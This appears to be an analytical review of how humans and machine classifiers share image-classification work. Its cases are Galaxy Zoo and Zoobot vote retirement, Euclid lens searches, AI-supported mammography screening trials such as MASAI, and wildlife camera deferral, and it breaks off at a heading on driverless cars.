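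When the run with SWAP alone ended, about 19,000 galaxies, or 8% of those with at least one vote, were still between the two thresholds. Some had received few votes in the 92 days. Others had many votes but would probably have needed more from later in the project. A third group had used up all the 30 to 40 votes that Galaxy Zoo 2 collected on them. The number of truly ambiguous galaxies is therefore lower than 19,000.

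In the full Galaxy Zoo 2 results, the vote fractions of these galaxies peak at about 0.6 for "smooth". Beck and colleagues interpret them as the hardest galaxies to classify. The peak might be at 0.6 instead of 0.5 because "featured" votes counted for more. If volunteers recognised 60% of featured galaxies and 75% of the others, a "featured" vote would multiply the odds that a galaxy is featured by 2.4, while a "smooth" vote would divide them by only about 1.9. After six votes for "smooth" and four for "featured", the probability would be 0.43, close to its starting value. The greater weight of "featured" votes would also help explain why SWAP found nearly all the featured galaxies but also labelled some as featured that most volunteers had called smooth.

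With enough votes, SWAP would eventually classify almost any galaxy, but the result could be misleading. For example, if volunteers were evenly split on a galaxy, and SWAP needed a lead of eight votes to label it "featured" or ten to label it "not featured", the lead would vary randomly until it reached one of these limits, after about 80 votes on average. SWAP would then report a probability of at least 0.99 or at most 0.004 that the galaxy is featured, even though half of volunteers would disagree with the label. SWAP's calculation assumes that every galaxy has a definite answer and that each vote is new evidence about it.

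Capping the number of votes prevents this. In the latest Euclid search, Holloway and colleagues removed any image from the first volunteer stage once it had 25 votes, whatever its score. They also warn that a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that 90% of such images are lenses, because volunteers' hit rates were estimated partly from simulated lenses.

### When the machine disagrees with volunteers

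The random forest labelled 7,060 galaxies as featured when most volunteers had not. These count as errors in the 93.1% figure, but Beck and colleagues looked at several hundred of them and judged that a majority really were featured.

About 40% of the 7,060 galaxies were close calls, with 40% to 50% of the votes for "featured" (again including "star or artifact"). For another 45%, that share was at most 35%, so volunteers had clearly preferred "smooth". Most of the galaxies in a sample from this second group were disks without spiral arms or a strong bar. The wording of the question may have contributed to the "smooth" votes. Volunteers had to decide whether a galaxy was "simply smooth and rounded, with no sign of a disk", and a disk with no visible detail can look smooth. The forest could recognise such galaxies from the measured distribution of their light.

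If half of the 7,060 galaxies were featured, the combined system's accuracy would be about 94.8% instead of 93.1%. But Beck and colleagues did not report a blind test, in which experts would classify these galaxies mixed with others without seeing the machine's labels. They also checked only one kind of disagreement. The forest may have been wrong about many of the galaxies that it labeled smooth and volunteers labeled featured, and the share of featured galaxies found did fall by five percentage points.

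The forest could correct volunteers even though it had learned from their votes. One possible explanation is that volunteers identified enough disks correctly for the forest to learn what disks' measurements have in common, and it could then recognise the same pattern in disks that volunteers had missed. If volunteers misclassified nearly every galaxy of some type, the forest would learn the mistake. Beck and colleagues recommend that experts review strong disagreements between the volunteers and the machine, and suggest further study of any galaxy that either classifies as featured.

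### More votes, an expert or a split result

More votes help when chance could explain the result. If a galaxy has three votes for "smooth" and three for "featured", the true share of people who would choose "smooth" could be almost anything. With 40 votes the standard error is about 0.08, so a 60:40 split could still come from an evenly divided population. With 100 votes the standard error is 0.05, and a 60:40 split probably reflects a real majority. Further votes would give a more precise estimate of the split but would not settle the disagreement.

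Experts are most useful where they see something that volunteers miss. Holloway and colleagues studied this with images from Euclid's Quick Data Release, a small early part of its survey. They asked 769 volunteers to grade candidate lenses as definite, probable, possible or not a lens, and compared their answers with those of about 50 researchers. For images that were not lenses, one researcher's answer was worth only 1.9 volunteers' answers. After six yes-or-no votes and five grades from volunteers, these images typically had a 0.97 probability of not being a lens, so there was little reason to use an expert's time on them. The researchers had a larger advantage on definite lenses. These figures may overstate the researchers' advantage, because their own consensus counted as the right answer.

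For probable and possible lenses, the researchers often disagreed, and their grades settled almost as slowly as the volunteers'. Asking one expert about such an image would replace a visible disagreement with one person's opinion. Holloway and colleagues think more grades would reduce the uncertainty, but the boundaries between grades would still be subjective. They would prefer probabilities calibrated on lenses that astronomers have confirmed with spectra. *Radio Galaxy Zoo EMU* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that volunteers come close to expert consensus once enough of them have answered independently, but this does not help when the experts have no consensus.

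Limited expert time also affects which objects a project finds. In the latest Euclid search for gravitational lenses, neural networks examined 68 million objects, volunteers about 300,000 and researchers just over 30,000. Holloway and colleagues estimate that the main search found 73% of the definite lenses, but only 34% of the definite and probable ones combined. The search missed thousands of lenses because researchers had time to check only the images that volunteers had scored highest, and less obvious lenses are less likely to score that high.

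If volunteers are still divided over a galaxy after many votes and no better image is available, the project can publish the vote fraction and the number of votes. A separate answer for bad images does not reliably identify these cases. In *Fishing for Jellyfish Galaxies* (2026), volunteers could use one answer to report that a galaxy was unclear or too small, or that the image had a problem. Their use of this answer was not clearly related to image quality, and many seem to have chosen it when they could not decide whether a galaxy was disturbed. A high share of "problem" votes may therefore be another sign of ambiguity.

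Stopping early makes published vote fractions less accurate. Suppose 63% of volunteers would call a galaxy featured, and the project stops collecting votes when "featured" leads by eight. Reaching that lead after 30 votes gives a count of 19 to 11 and a vote fraction of 0.63, while reaching it after 12 gives 10 to 2 and a fraction of 0.83. Galaxies that leave the queue early will tend to have fractions that are too extreme. This matters less if the votes are mainly for training a network, as in Galaxy Zoo's Euclid campaign, where Walmsley and colleagues requested only five votes on most galaxies and did not expect astronomers to use the votes directly. A project that wants to publish vote fractions should collect a fixed number of votes on every galaxy, or at least on a random sample to measure how much early stopping has distorted the others.

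## Galaxy Zoo's human and machine system in live use

A project can ask people about an image to classify that image, or to train the network that will classify the others. These purposes can call for different images. To find out whether one galaxy is a gravitational lens, astronomers need answers about that galaxy, even if the network never has to classify another like it. To train the network, they need galaxies whose labels will improve its predictions for many others. Choosing images for their value in training is called active learning.

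### A simulation with old votes

The 2019 paper *Galaxy Zoo* tests active learning on votes that Galaxy Zoo 2 had already collected. For the "smooth" question, the astronomers first trained a network on 256 random galaxies. A program then ranked the other galaxies by mutual information (how much the network's dropout passes disagree) and added the top 128, with their recorded votes, to the training set. The program retrained the network and repeated the process for 20 rounds. For bars, which are harder to recognise, it started with 512 galaxies and added 256 at a time. For comparison, the astronomers trained networks on equal numbers of randomly chosen galaxies. They ran each simulation four times and tested the networks on 2,500 random galaxies.

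Active learning beat random selection in every run. For "smooth", it reduced the typical error in the predicted vote fraction to 0.117 after adding 256 galaxies, 60% fewer than the 640 that random selection needed. For bars, it reached an error of 0.17 after adding 1,280 galaxies, a little over 35% fewer than the 2,048 needed with random selection.

These are the largest savings in the simulations, and they don't count the random galaxies that each network started with. With those included, the savings are 43% for "smooth" and 30% for bars. Once the training sets grew to about 3,000 galaxies for "smooth" and 6,000 for bars, both ways of choosing galaxies gave similar accuracy. The astronomers thought that their small network had reached its limit and that a larger one might have kept improving.

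Galaxy Zoo 2 volunteers classified about 800 galaxies a day on average. At that rate, the 768 galaxies saved on bars would take them about a day. Training a network on a few thousand galaxies, instead of asking volunteers about all 304,122, saves far more work than choosing those few thousand well.

The astronomers examined one simulation for each question to see which galaxies the program selected. Most galaxies in the collection are smooth and have no bar, so a random sample contains few examples of anything else. Active learning selected more galaxies with features and more with bars than random sampling did, and for the bar question it also selected nearer galaxies. The astronomers suggest that nearer galaxies were more useful for training the network because their images are clearer and more of them have bars.

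If so, the most ambiguous images were not the most useful for training. A blurred galaxy that divides volunteers may show little about what a bar looks like. But this explanation rests on a single run, and some of the benefit may have come from a better balance between barred and unbarred galaxies. The simulation compared active learning only with random selection, so it doesn't show whether a deliberately balanced sample would have worked as well.

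### Active learning on the live site

Galaxy Zoo DECaLS introduced active learning in June 2019, part-way through its last campaign. Until then, each galaxy had received about 40 votes. Afterwards, the project collected 40 votes on the galaxies it chose for training and at least five on the rest.

In each cycle, Walmsley and colleagues retrained the network on every galaxy in the campaign that had a full set of votes. They then ranked a random 32,768 of the remaining galaxies and uploaded the top 1,000, which volunteers took one to four weeks to classify.

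Ranking only some of the galaxies saved computing time and made the selection less extreme. In informal tests, the galaxies with the highest scores were often so unusual that the network might not have learned much from them, though an astronomer looking for new kinds of object might want to see them. The selection also picked out some faulty images, so the project stopped showing an image once five volunteers had called it an artifact.

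Volunteers classified 6,939 galaxies chosen through active learning, less than 3% of the galaxies astronomers used to train the network for the published catalogue. The program chose them using only the older 2019 network's predictions for the opening question. The published network's accuracy is therefore not a good measure of how much active learning helped.

Active learning affected which galaxies have many votes. The chosen galaxies were far more likely to have features than those that volunteers had classified earlier, so an estimate of the share of spirals based on them alone would be too high. The full catalogue has at least 30 votes for 139,919 galaxies, about five for another 173,870, and the network's predictions for all of them.

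### Galaxies outside the 99% figure

Walmsley and colleagues report that their network was about 99% accurate on every question, counting only galaxies where more than 80% of volunteers chose the same answer. The table separates these galaxies from the others in the test. Its last column is calculated from the published accuracies and counts.

| Question | Galaxies tested | Share with over 80% agreement | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the others |
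|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a disk seen edge-on? | 3,803 | 92% | 99.8% | 87% |
| Smooth or featured? | 11,346 | 31% | 99.97% | 91% |
| Is there a bar? | 2,859 | 19% | 99.5% | 78% |
| How tightly do the arms wind? | 1,997 | 11% | 99.1% | 76% |
| How large is the central bulge? | 2,859 | 8% | 100% | 83% |

For bars, the 99% accuracy figure excludes four-fifths of the galaxies. The network disagreed with the volunteers' most popular answer on 22% of the excluded galaxies, or about 516, but on only three of those included. Many of the 516 may be close votes rather than real mistakes, but they are also the galaxies that a project would be most likely to hand to people.

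### Cosmic Dawn's retirement rule

The Cosmic Dawn project used Zoobot to decide when volunteers could stop looking at a galaxy. The project's catalogue, *Galaxy Zoo*, describes how volunteers classified images from the Subaru telescope in Hawaii between October 2022 and May 2023. The astronomers started with about 350,000 objects. They kept only 47,347 of the brighter ones because most of the fainter ones would have looked smooth and featureless, making the work less interesting for volunteers.

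Volunteers classified 16,671 of the images without a machine's help, giving each at least 40 votes. The team used these votes to retrain Zoobot, which had already learned from earlier Galaxy Zoo projects. The team then used Zoobot's predictions to manage the queue for the other 30,676 images.

Zoobot retired a galaxy if it was at least 90% confident that fewer than 20% of volunteers would choose "features or disk". Suppose it expects 10% of volunteers to choose that answer. With Dirichlet parameters of 1 for "features or disk" and 9 for the other answers combined, the chance that the true share is below 20% is

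1 − 0.8⁹ = 0.87,

so the galaxy stays in the queue. With parameters of 10 and 90, the expected share is still 10%, but the prediction is more precise. The chance is then above 99%, and the galaxy is retired.

Every week, the team retrained Zoobot on all the votes so far and ran it on the images again. Galaxies could move between the queue and the hidden set as the predictions changed. An image that was not hidden left the queue after about 40 votes.

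This rule differs from deferring the least certain images to volunteers. Even when Zoobot predicted with high confidence that 95% of volunteers would see features in a clear spiral, the galaxy went to about 40 people. The project did not need that many people to establish that the galaxy had features, but their answers to later questions, such as the number of spiral arms, may have been useful, and the team wanted volunteers to see interesting galaxies.

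The rule could also retire an image when Zoobot's prediction left it unclear what the image showed. Volunteers found it hard to distinguish faint stars from smooth, round galaxies in these images. Suppose Zoobot predicted that half the volunteers would choose "smooth" and nearly all the rest would choose the answer for stars and faulty images. Very few would choose "features or disk", so the rule could retire the image without settling whether it showed a star.

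### How much work Zoobot saved

Zoobot retired 77.8% of the 30,676 images before they had 40 votes, including 528 that no volunteer had seen and 19,686 with between one and nine votes. The average number of votes per image fell to 14. If Zoobot's predictions for a galaxy were still uncertain after the first few votes, they usually remained uncertain, and the galaxy received the full 40.

The catalogue gives four estimates of how much faster this made the project.

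| Speed-up | How the team calculated it |
|---|---|
| About 5 | Early tests |
| About 2.4 | Images finished per day: 370 with Zoobot, 153 without |
| About 2.9 | Average votes per image: 14 with Zoobot, 40 without |
| About 7 | Average votes on the images retired early: 6 instead of 40 |

The figure of 2.9 is the best measure of volunteers' work. The daily rate also depends on how many people take part, and more did when the project ran without Zoobot. The figure of 7 leaves out the images that still needed 40 votes. These made up just over a fifth of the total, so the speed-up could not have exceeded about 4.5 even if the other images had needed no votes.

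Training Zoobot also required the 16,671 fully classified images. Including votes on those images, the project used about 1.1 million votes on the opening question instead of 1.9 million, a 1.7-fold speed-up. A larger survey could get closer to a 2.9-fold speed-up because the training images would be a smaller share of the total.

Some evidence suggests that Zoobot retired the right galaxies. Of the images that left the queue with one to four votes, 62% had a majority for "smooth" and only 3% had a majority for "features or disk". But so few votes are weak evidence about any one galaxy. Zoobot had also trained on these votes before retiring many of the images, so the votes are not an independent check. It would be more reliable to have 40 volunteers classify each of a few hundred randomly chosen retired galaxies.

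The team also hoped that removing plain galaxies would keep volunteers interested. The work was spread more evenly than in an earlier project of similar size. The most active 18% of logged-in volunteers made 80% of the classifications, compared with the most active 9% in the earlier project. The astronomers suggest that Zoobot may have helped, but the earlier project had about ten times as many volunteers and used different images, which could also explain the difference.

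### Perfect agreement on training data

After the project ended, the astronomers trained a newer version of Zoobot on the votes from Cosmic Dawn and earlier projects. They report that it predicted the volunteers' answer to the opening question with 100% accuracy. They point out that a high score was to be expected, because they tested the network on some of the same galaxies it had trained on.

The test also covered only galaxies with at least 40 votes and more than 80% agreement. For the opening question, that left 1,958 galaxies, fewer than a tenth of those with 40 votes. The result shows that Zoobot could reproduce clear answers it had already seen, but not how well the live version predicted votes on new galaxies.

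Zoobot also did poorly on rare answers, despite its high overall accuracy. On the question about mergers, its accuracy rounded to 100%. But when the astronomers measured the share of galaxies Zoobot got right for each answer and averaged these shares, the result was only 67%. Nearly all the galaxies in the test showed no sign of a merger, so mistakes on the few that did barely affected the overall accuracy. For the question about bars, the same average was 72%.

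Zoobot looks less accurate when its vote fractions are compared with the volunteers'. The average difference was below 0.1 for 19 of the 44 possible answers and below 0.2 for 30. Some of the larger differences came from questions that very few volunteers had reached. When the astronomers required at least five votes on the question, the average difference fell to about 0.12 or less for nearly every answer.

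They also checked whether Zoobot's predicted uncertainties were realistic by dividing each difference by the standard deviation Zoobot had predicted. The average was 0.95, and they concluded that the uncertainties were about the right size. If the errors followed a normal distribution, a perfectly calibrated network would average 0.80, so the uncertainties may have been slightly too small overall. The average also varied between answers. On the opening question, the uncertainties were too large, so Zoobot was underconfident.

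If the version that managed the queue was underconfident in the same way, it would have kept some featureless galaxies in the queue. That would have wasted votes, but it would not have removed galaxies that people needed to see.

### Lenses among the retired galaxies

The last question in Cosmic Dawn asked about rare features, including gravitational lenses. Volunteers could choose several answers to it. Zoobot's training method could not handle this, so the team left the question out. A smooth galaxy with a faint arc beside it could therefore meet the retirement rule, even if the arc was the most interesting thing in the image.

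Near the end of the project, the team set up a separate search on Galaxy Zoo's mobile app. After removing likely stars and faulty images, they included 22,587 galaxies that had not received a full set of votes. Volunteers answered only whether the image contained a lens. An image left this search after ten votes, or after six if all six were "no".

The astronomers combined the results with lenses from the main project and from the forum, where volunteers could tag interesting images. After experts examined the candidates, 57 remained, including six that the Euclid team had already found.

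| How volunteers found them | Candidates before checking | Lenses found | Lenses found no other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least six votes for "lens or arc" in the main project | 179 | 23 | 2 |
| Forum tags | 467 | 34 | 11 |
| Mobile search | 501 | 23 | 21 |

Without the mobile search, the project would have missed 21 of the 57 lenses. The experts gave 27 of the 57 their lowest grade, so not all of the lenses are certain.

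Early retirement made lenses hard to find in the main project. A candidate needed at least six votes for "lens or arc", but half of the galaxies that Zoobot retired had four votes or fewer in total, so those galaxies could not qualify however obvious the lens was. Early retirement also gave fewer people the chance to notice a lens and tag it on the forum.

However, early retirement may not explain all 21. The mobile search asked about lenses directly, while volunteers in the main project reached that question last. A direct question might also have revealed more lenses among the fully classified galaxies, but the team did not include those in the mobile search. Running the same search on both the fully classified galaxies and those retired early would show how many lenses the project missed because of early retirement and how many because of how it asked about them.

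At six to ten votes per image, the extra search needed about 136,000 to 226,000 quick yes-or-no answers. That was fewer than the roughly 800,000 votes Zoobot had saved on the opening question, many of which would have led to further questions.

### Training Zoobot for Euclid

The Euclid catalogue contains Zoobot's predictions for 380,111 galaxies and no volunteer votes. The galaxies come from Euclid's first public data release, known as Q1. Zoobot had to be ready before the Q1 images were available, so volunteers classified 114,000 galaxies from other parts of the survey. Walmsley and colleagues used the volunteers' answers only to train and test Zoobot.

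The campaign collected 2.9 million classifications from 9,976 volunteers, more than half of them in the first month. The classification total appears to count each answer to each question separately, since it works out to about 4.5 answers each time someone viewed a galaxy.

The astronomers chose the images by size and brightness rather than by Zoobot's uncertainty. A galaxy had to cover more than 1,200 pixels, or be fairly bright and cover more than 200. This kept out most of the small, featureless galaxies, which are easy to classify automatically and might discourage volunteers. The team took the images from areas spread across the southern half of the survey. Choosing by uncertainty would have meant waiting for votes between rounds, and only a few rounds would have fit into a one-month campaign.

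Most galaxies received five votes instead of the usual 40. The team collected five votes each on 110,000 galaxies, when the same number of votes would have provided 40 each for only about 13,750. The astronomers hypothesized that the greater variety of galaxies would help Zoobot more than precise vote fractions would. This is plausible because their training method gives less weight to galaxies with few votes.

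Zoobot also needed less training than a new network because the astronomers kept the features it had learned from earlier surveys and trained only a final layer to connect them with the answers about Euclid images. They produced the catalogue in weeks, while earlier Galaxy Zoo catalogues had taken three and a half to five years.

### Where Zoobot's errors lie

To test Zoobot on Euclid images, the astronomers compared its predictions with volunteers' votes on 3,500 galaxies that had 25 votes each. On the opening question, Zoobot always chose the same answer as the volunteers when their vote was decisive. It made errors as the vote fraction approached 0.5.

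Many of these errors come from chance in the votes. If 55% of all possible volunteers would call a galaxy featured, there is about a 31% chance that most of a sample of 25 would not. A network that correctly predicted 55% would then count as wrong. If 70% would call it featured, the chance falls to about 2%.

The astronomers estimated this effect by simulating a perfect network. For each galaxy, they drew 25 new votes at random, treating the recorded vote fraction as the true one, and checked how often the majority changed. By their estimate, a perfect network would make about 30% fewer errors than Zoobot. Most of the difference came from a slight bias towards "featured". Asking people about the galaxies Zoobot gets "wrong" would therefore correct fewer real mistakes than the accuracy figures suggest.

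Zoobot can identify many of these galaxies without any votes. Its predicted vote fractions were typically within 0.1 of the volunteers', so when volunteers are evenly divided, the prediction will usually be between 0.4 and 0.6. A project could show volunteers the galaxies with predictions in that range, although their votes might only confirm the split.

### Later Euclid work and Rubin

Euclid should eventually provide detailed images of about 100 million galaxies. All Galaxy Zoo projects together have covered fewer than 2 million in 15 years, and Walmsley and colleagues expect volunteers to see at most a few percent of Euclid's galaxies. They plan to ask volunteers about galaxies in the Q1 areas once deeper images are available.

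Astronomers are already using the predictions in place of votes. *Euclid*, the 2026 study of galaxy clusters, uses Zoobot's predicted vote fractions to classify 1,754 galaxies in 71 clusters. It confirms that smooth galaxies are more common in the crowded centres of clusters. If Zoobot's mistakes are unrelated to a galaxy's position, they would make this pattern look weaker but would not create it. However, a neighbouring galaxy might affect the prediction, and mistakes that are more common in crowded areas could be a bigger problem.

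In the latest Euclid search for gravitational lenses, described by Holloway and colleagues, people still make the final decision on individual images, because an accurate prediction for another galaxy cannot make up for a missed lens.

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile will photograph 18,000 square degrees of the southern sky repeatedly over ten years. The Cosmic Dawn astronomers published their images and classifications partly to help train networks for Rubin, whose images should be about as sharp as theirs. They found that Zoobot's predictions were less accurate on Cosmic Dawn's deep images than in earlier projects, and concluded that it needs to be trained on more deep images, especially examples of the rarer answers.

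## Human review in medical screening, wildlife monitoring and driving

Machines can pick out images that need more human attention in astronomy, medical screening and driving, but the consequences of a mistake are very different. If Zoobot mislabels a galaxy, nobody gets hurt and astronomers can correct the catalogue years later, whereas a patient may die of a cancer that a screening programme misses. A driverless car may have only seconds to deal with a confusing scene.

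### One reader or two

In most European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). The second reading finds few extra cancers, an estimated 0.44 per 1,000 women according to a figure cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. At that rate, finding one extra cancer takes about 2,300 second readings, or about 45 hours if a radiologist reads 50 examinations an hour.

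The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), in southwest Sweden, tested whether AI could be used to select which scans need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. A radiologist therefore saw every scan, and only radiologists could recall a woman for further tests.

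The program also influenced how the radiologists read. They could see every score. For scans scored 8 to 10, they first read the scan without marks and could then see marks on suspicious areas. They had instructions to recall women whose scores were in the highest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read, so the same 16 people worked on both groups.

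An interim analysis covered the first 80,033 women. The table shows the results for those in the AI group.

| Risk score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

(The program gave no score for another 306 examinations.)

The 7% of examinations with a score of 10 contained 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. At 50 readings an hour, finding one cancer among these examinations took about half an hour, even with two readers. It took about four hours among examinations with scores of 8 or 9, and 100 hours among those with scores of 1 to 7.

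*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening.

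| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group, saving about 970 hours at 50 readings an hour. The reduction could not have been much above 50%, because every scan still got at least one of the usual two readings. Radiologists also found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with almost the same number of false alarms.

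### Cancers found between screenings

Interval cancers are the main test of whether less reading led to more missed cancers. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group, or 12% fewer with AI. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more, so the trial narrowly met its target. It shows that the AI method is unlikely to be much worse than double reading, but not that it prevents interval cancers. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is therefore too strong.

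The interval cancers in the AI group looked somewhat less dangerous. In that group, 75 were invasive, compared with 89 in the other group, and 38 were large or advanced, compared with 48. These comparisons are only descriptive, and the numbers are small.

The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret because the AI group had more cancers in total. Counting both cancers found at screening and interval cancers, there were 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Random assignment should have put a similar number of women with cancer in each group, and chance would typically produce a difference of only about 28. Most of the 65 extra cancers would therefore probably have stayed undiagnosed until at least the next screening without AI. Finding them early may have helped some of these women, but others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning that their cancer would never have harmed them.

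Sensitivity rises in either case. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been 338/431, or 78.4%. More than two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and the rest from fewer interval cancers.

Hernström and colleagues provide some evidence against widespread overdiagnosis. Radiologists found 68 in situ cancers (which have not spread into surrounding tissue) in the AI group and 45 in the other group. About half of the increase was in high-grade cancers, and none was in the lowest grade, which is least likely to become dangerous. However, Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Later screenings could help settle the question, because fewer cancers should appear in the AI group later if the extra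 ones were simply found early.

The trial changed the number of readers and also gave them risk scores and marks on suspicious areas, so its results can't separate the effects of these changes. Having fewer readers is unlikely to have increased the number of cancers found, so the scores and marks probably did. Lång and colleagues intended the scores to influence radiologists, who might be less inclined to recall women with low scores and more suspicious of scans with high ones.

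In MASAI, examinations scored 10 had a cancer rate more than 300 times as high as those scored 1 to 7, so the scores were useful to radiologists. The machine's guess on deferred wildlife images was right only 57.7% of the time, which may explain why the evidence there favours hiding it. Lång and colleagues still warn that people could come to rely on the program too much over time. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so something else may have caused the decline.

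The results also come from one reading centre, one type of X-ray machine and one AI system, and most of the radiologists were experienced. A screening programme with less experienced readers might manage less well with one reader per scan.

### What old scans cannot show

Before running a trial, researchers can test a hand-over rule on old scans from patients whose outcomes are known. Leibig and colleagues did this in 2022 with more than 100,000 examinations. Their program decided the cases it was confident about and left the others to radiologists. The radiology news site AuntMinnie gives the results in *Radiologists and AI*.

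| | Cancers detected | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Program and radiologist together | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The program did worse than the radiologists on both measures, but the two together did better than either alone. This can happen if the program makes most of its mistakes on the cases it refers to the radiologists. In one of the test sets, the program could have cleared 63% of the examinations as normal.

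A study like this combines the program's scores with decisions that radiologists made without seeing those scores. In live use, a low score might make a radiologist less careful, and reading only doubtful scans might be more tiring. When MASAI began, Lång said in AuntMinnieEurope's *Swedish group investigates how AI can enhance breast screening* that AI's influence on radiologists' decisions was still unknown and needed testing in practice.

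Old records also leave out what nobody investigated. If the program flags a scan that radiologists had cleared, there is usually no biopsy to show whether the woman had cancer, so researchers can only check whether doctors diagnosed her with it later.

Old records also don't show whether radiologists would act on a warning. In earlier studies with the same version of Transpara, about 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10 at the previous screening. If radiologists had recognised all of these, interval cancers would have fallen by almost half. In MASAI, the best estimate was a fall of 12%, and even the optimistic end of the confidence interval was a fall of only 35%.

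A radiologist cannot tell from a high score alone which women have cancer. In MASAI's interim results, radiologists recalled 416 of the 2,875 women with a score of 10. Recalling all of them would have added 2,459 recalls to the 861 in the whole AI group. Lång and colleagues cite evidence that only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. For the rest, a radiologist might have little reason to recall the woman even after a warning.

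### Scans that nobody reads

A programme can save more work by letting the machine clear low-risk scans without a person reading them. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes an early study of old scans in which the 60% of scans with the lowest scores included none of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening.

Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study that has since tested the idea in practice, with 31,301 women who had mammograms between 2022 and 2024. An AI program classified low-risk scans as normal, and two radiologists read the others with its help. The workload fell by 63.6%, more than is possible when a radiologist reads every scan.

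The AI method found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for standard double reading. Recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. That is one more cancer found and seven more recalls per 1,000 women, so about six of the extra recalls were false alarms. Both increases came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles, both rates stayed about the same.

These results do not settle whether it is safe to leave low-risk scans unread. If a program clears a scan that shows a cancer, the woman may learn of the cancer only when she has symptoms or at a later screening. Researchers therefore need to count the interval cancers among women whose scans nobody read.

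MASAI gives a rough idea of the possible loss. Six of the 244 cancers in its interim AI group, or 2.5%, came from scans with scores of 1 to 7. Skipping those scans would have saved about 600 hours of reading and delayed the detection of at least those six cancers. Radiologists may have overlooked others because they knew the scores were low. A programme would have to decide whether 100 hours of a radiologist's time could do more good elsewhere than finding one of these cancers would.

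Another option is to use the machine as the second reader for some scans. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* modelled two versions of this. One reduced the workload by 44% but missed one cancer that ordinary double reading had found, while the other reduced it by 37% and missed none. Both results were calculated from a live study, so they have some of the same weaknesses as tests on old scans.

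There is stronger evidence that AI reduces work than that it increases the number of cancers found. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, an analysis of studies covering more than a million examinations, found that sorting scans by risk reduced first readings by 44% to 70%. But across all the ways of using AI, the cancer detection rate was almost the same as with standard double reading, and the MASAI trial was an outlier among the sorting studies.

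Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* that the evidence supports using AI as a second reader or to sort scans, but not to replace radiologists. They found that accuracy varied too much between studies for a new screening programme to rely on the average, and they recommend testing the AI locally first.

Some other kinds of medical screening already allow more automation. Sánchez describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes where a program looked for retinal damage without a specialist checking its answers. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the condition. These results met the trial's targets, but error rates that are acceptable for one disease may not be acceptable for another.

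### Wildlife cameras

Wildlife monitoring is closer to Galaxy Zoo because automatic cameras produce far more photographs than ecologists can inspect, and one wrong label rarely hurts anyone. A project can have people review the least certain classifications and still leave most of the mistakes uncorrected.

The Snapshot Serengeti classifier in Bondi and colleagues' 2021 study was 97.8% accurate on the 99% of photographs it kept and 57.7% accurate on the 1% it deferred. At those rates, it would make about 2,370 mistakes on kept photographs and 460 on deferred ones among the 109,000 photographs in the study's monthly estimate. A deferred photograph was about 19 times as likely to be misclassified, but the classifier kept 99 times as many photographs as it deferred.

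In the experiment, people would have labelled about 60% of the deferred photographs correctly, so human review would have removed about 25 of the 2,830 mistakes. Even perfect reviewers could have removed only 460. Newer classifiers are probably more accurate, but a project can make the same calculation for any classifier before asking volunteers to help.

Sending more photographs to people does not necessarily solve the problem. Individual volunteers were about 96% accurate on ordinary photographs, slightly less accurate than the classifier was on the photographs it kept. A majority vote of three volunteers would be right about 99.5% of the time if they made mistakes independently, but volunteers often struggle with the same photographs. Having three volunteers label every kept photograph would also take more than 320,000 classifications a month.

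Whether the remaining mistakes matter depends on what ecologists want to know. An animal that stays near a camera may appear in several photographs, so missing it once may not change the record. False sightings of rare species are a bigger problem. About 76,000 of the 109,000 photographs would contain no animal. If the classifier reported a rare species in 0.1% of these, it would produce 76 false sightings, perhaps more than the real ones. A project could have a person check every reported sighting of such a species, whatever the confidence score.

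A classifier may also be less accurate at new camera sites. A fixed camera photographs the same background repeatedly, so the classifier could learn to associate a species with a certain tree or waterhole. Testing it on other photographs from the same camera would not reveal this, so researchers need to keep all the photographs from some cameras out of training and test on those.

A project should also run a separate random audit for each new camera. If the classifier does worse there than elsewhere, the project could lower coverage for that camera or collect more training labels from it.

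### Remote help for driverless cars

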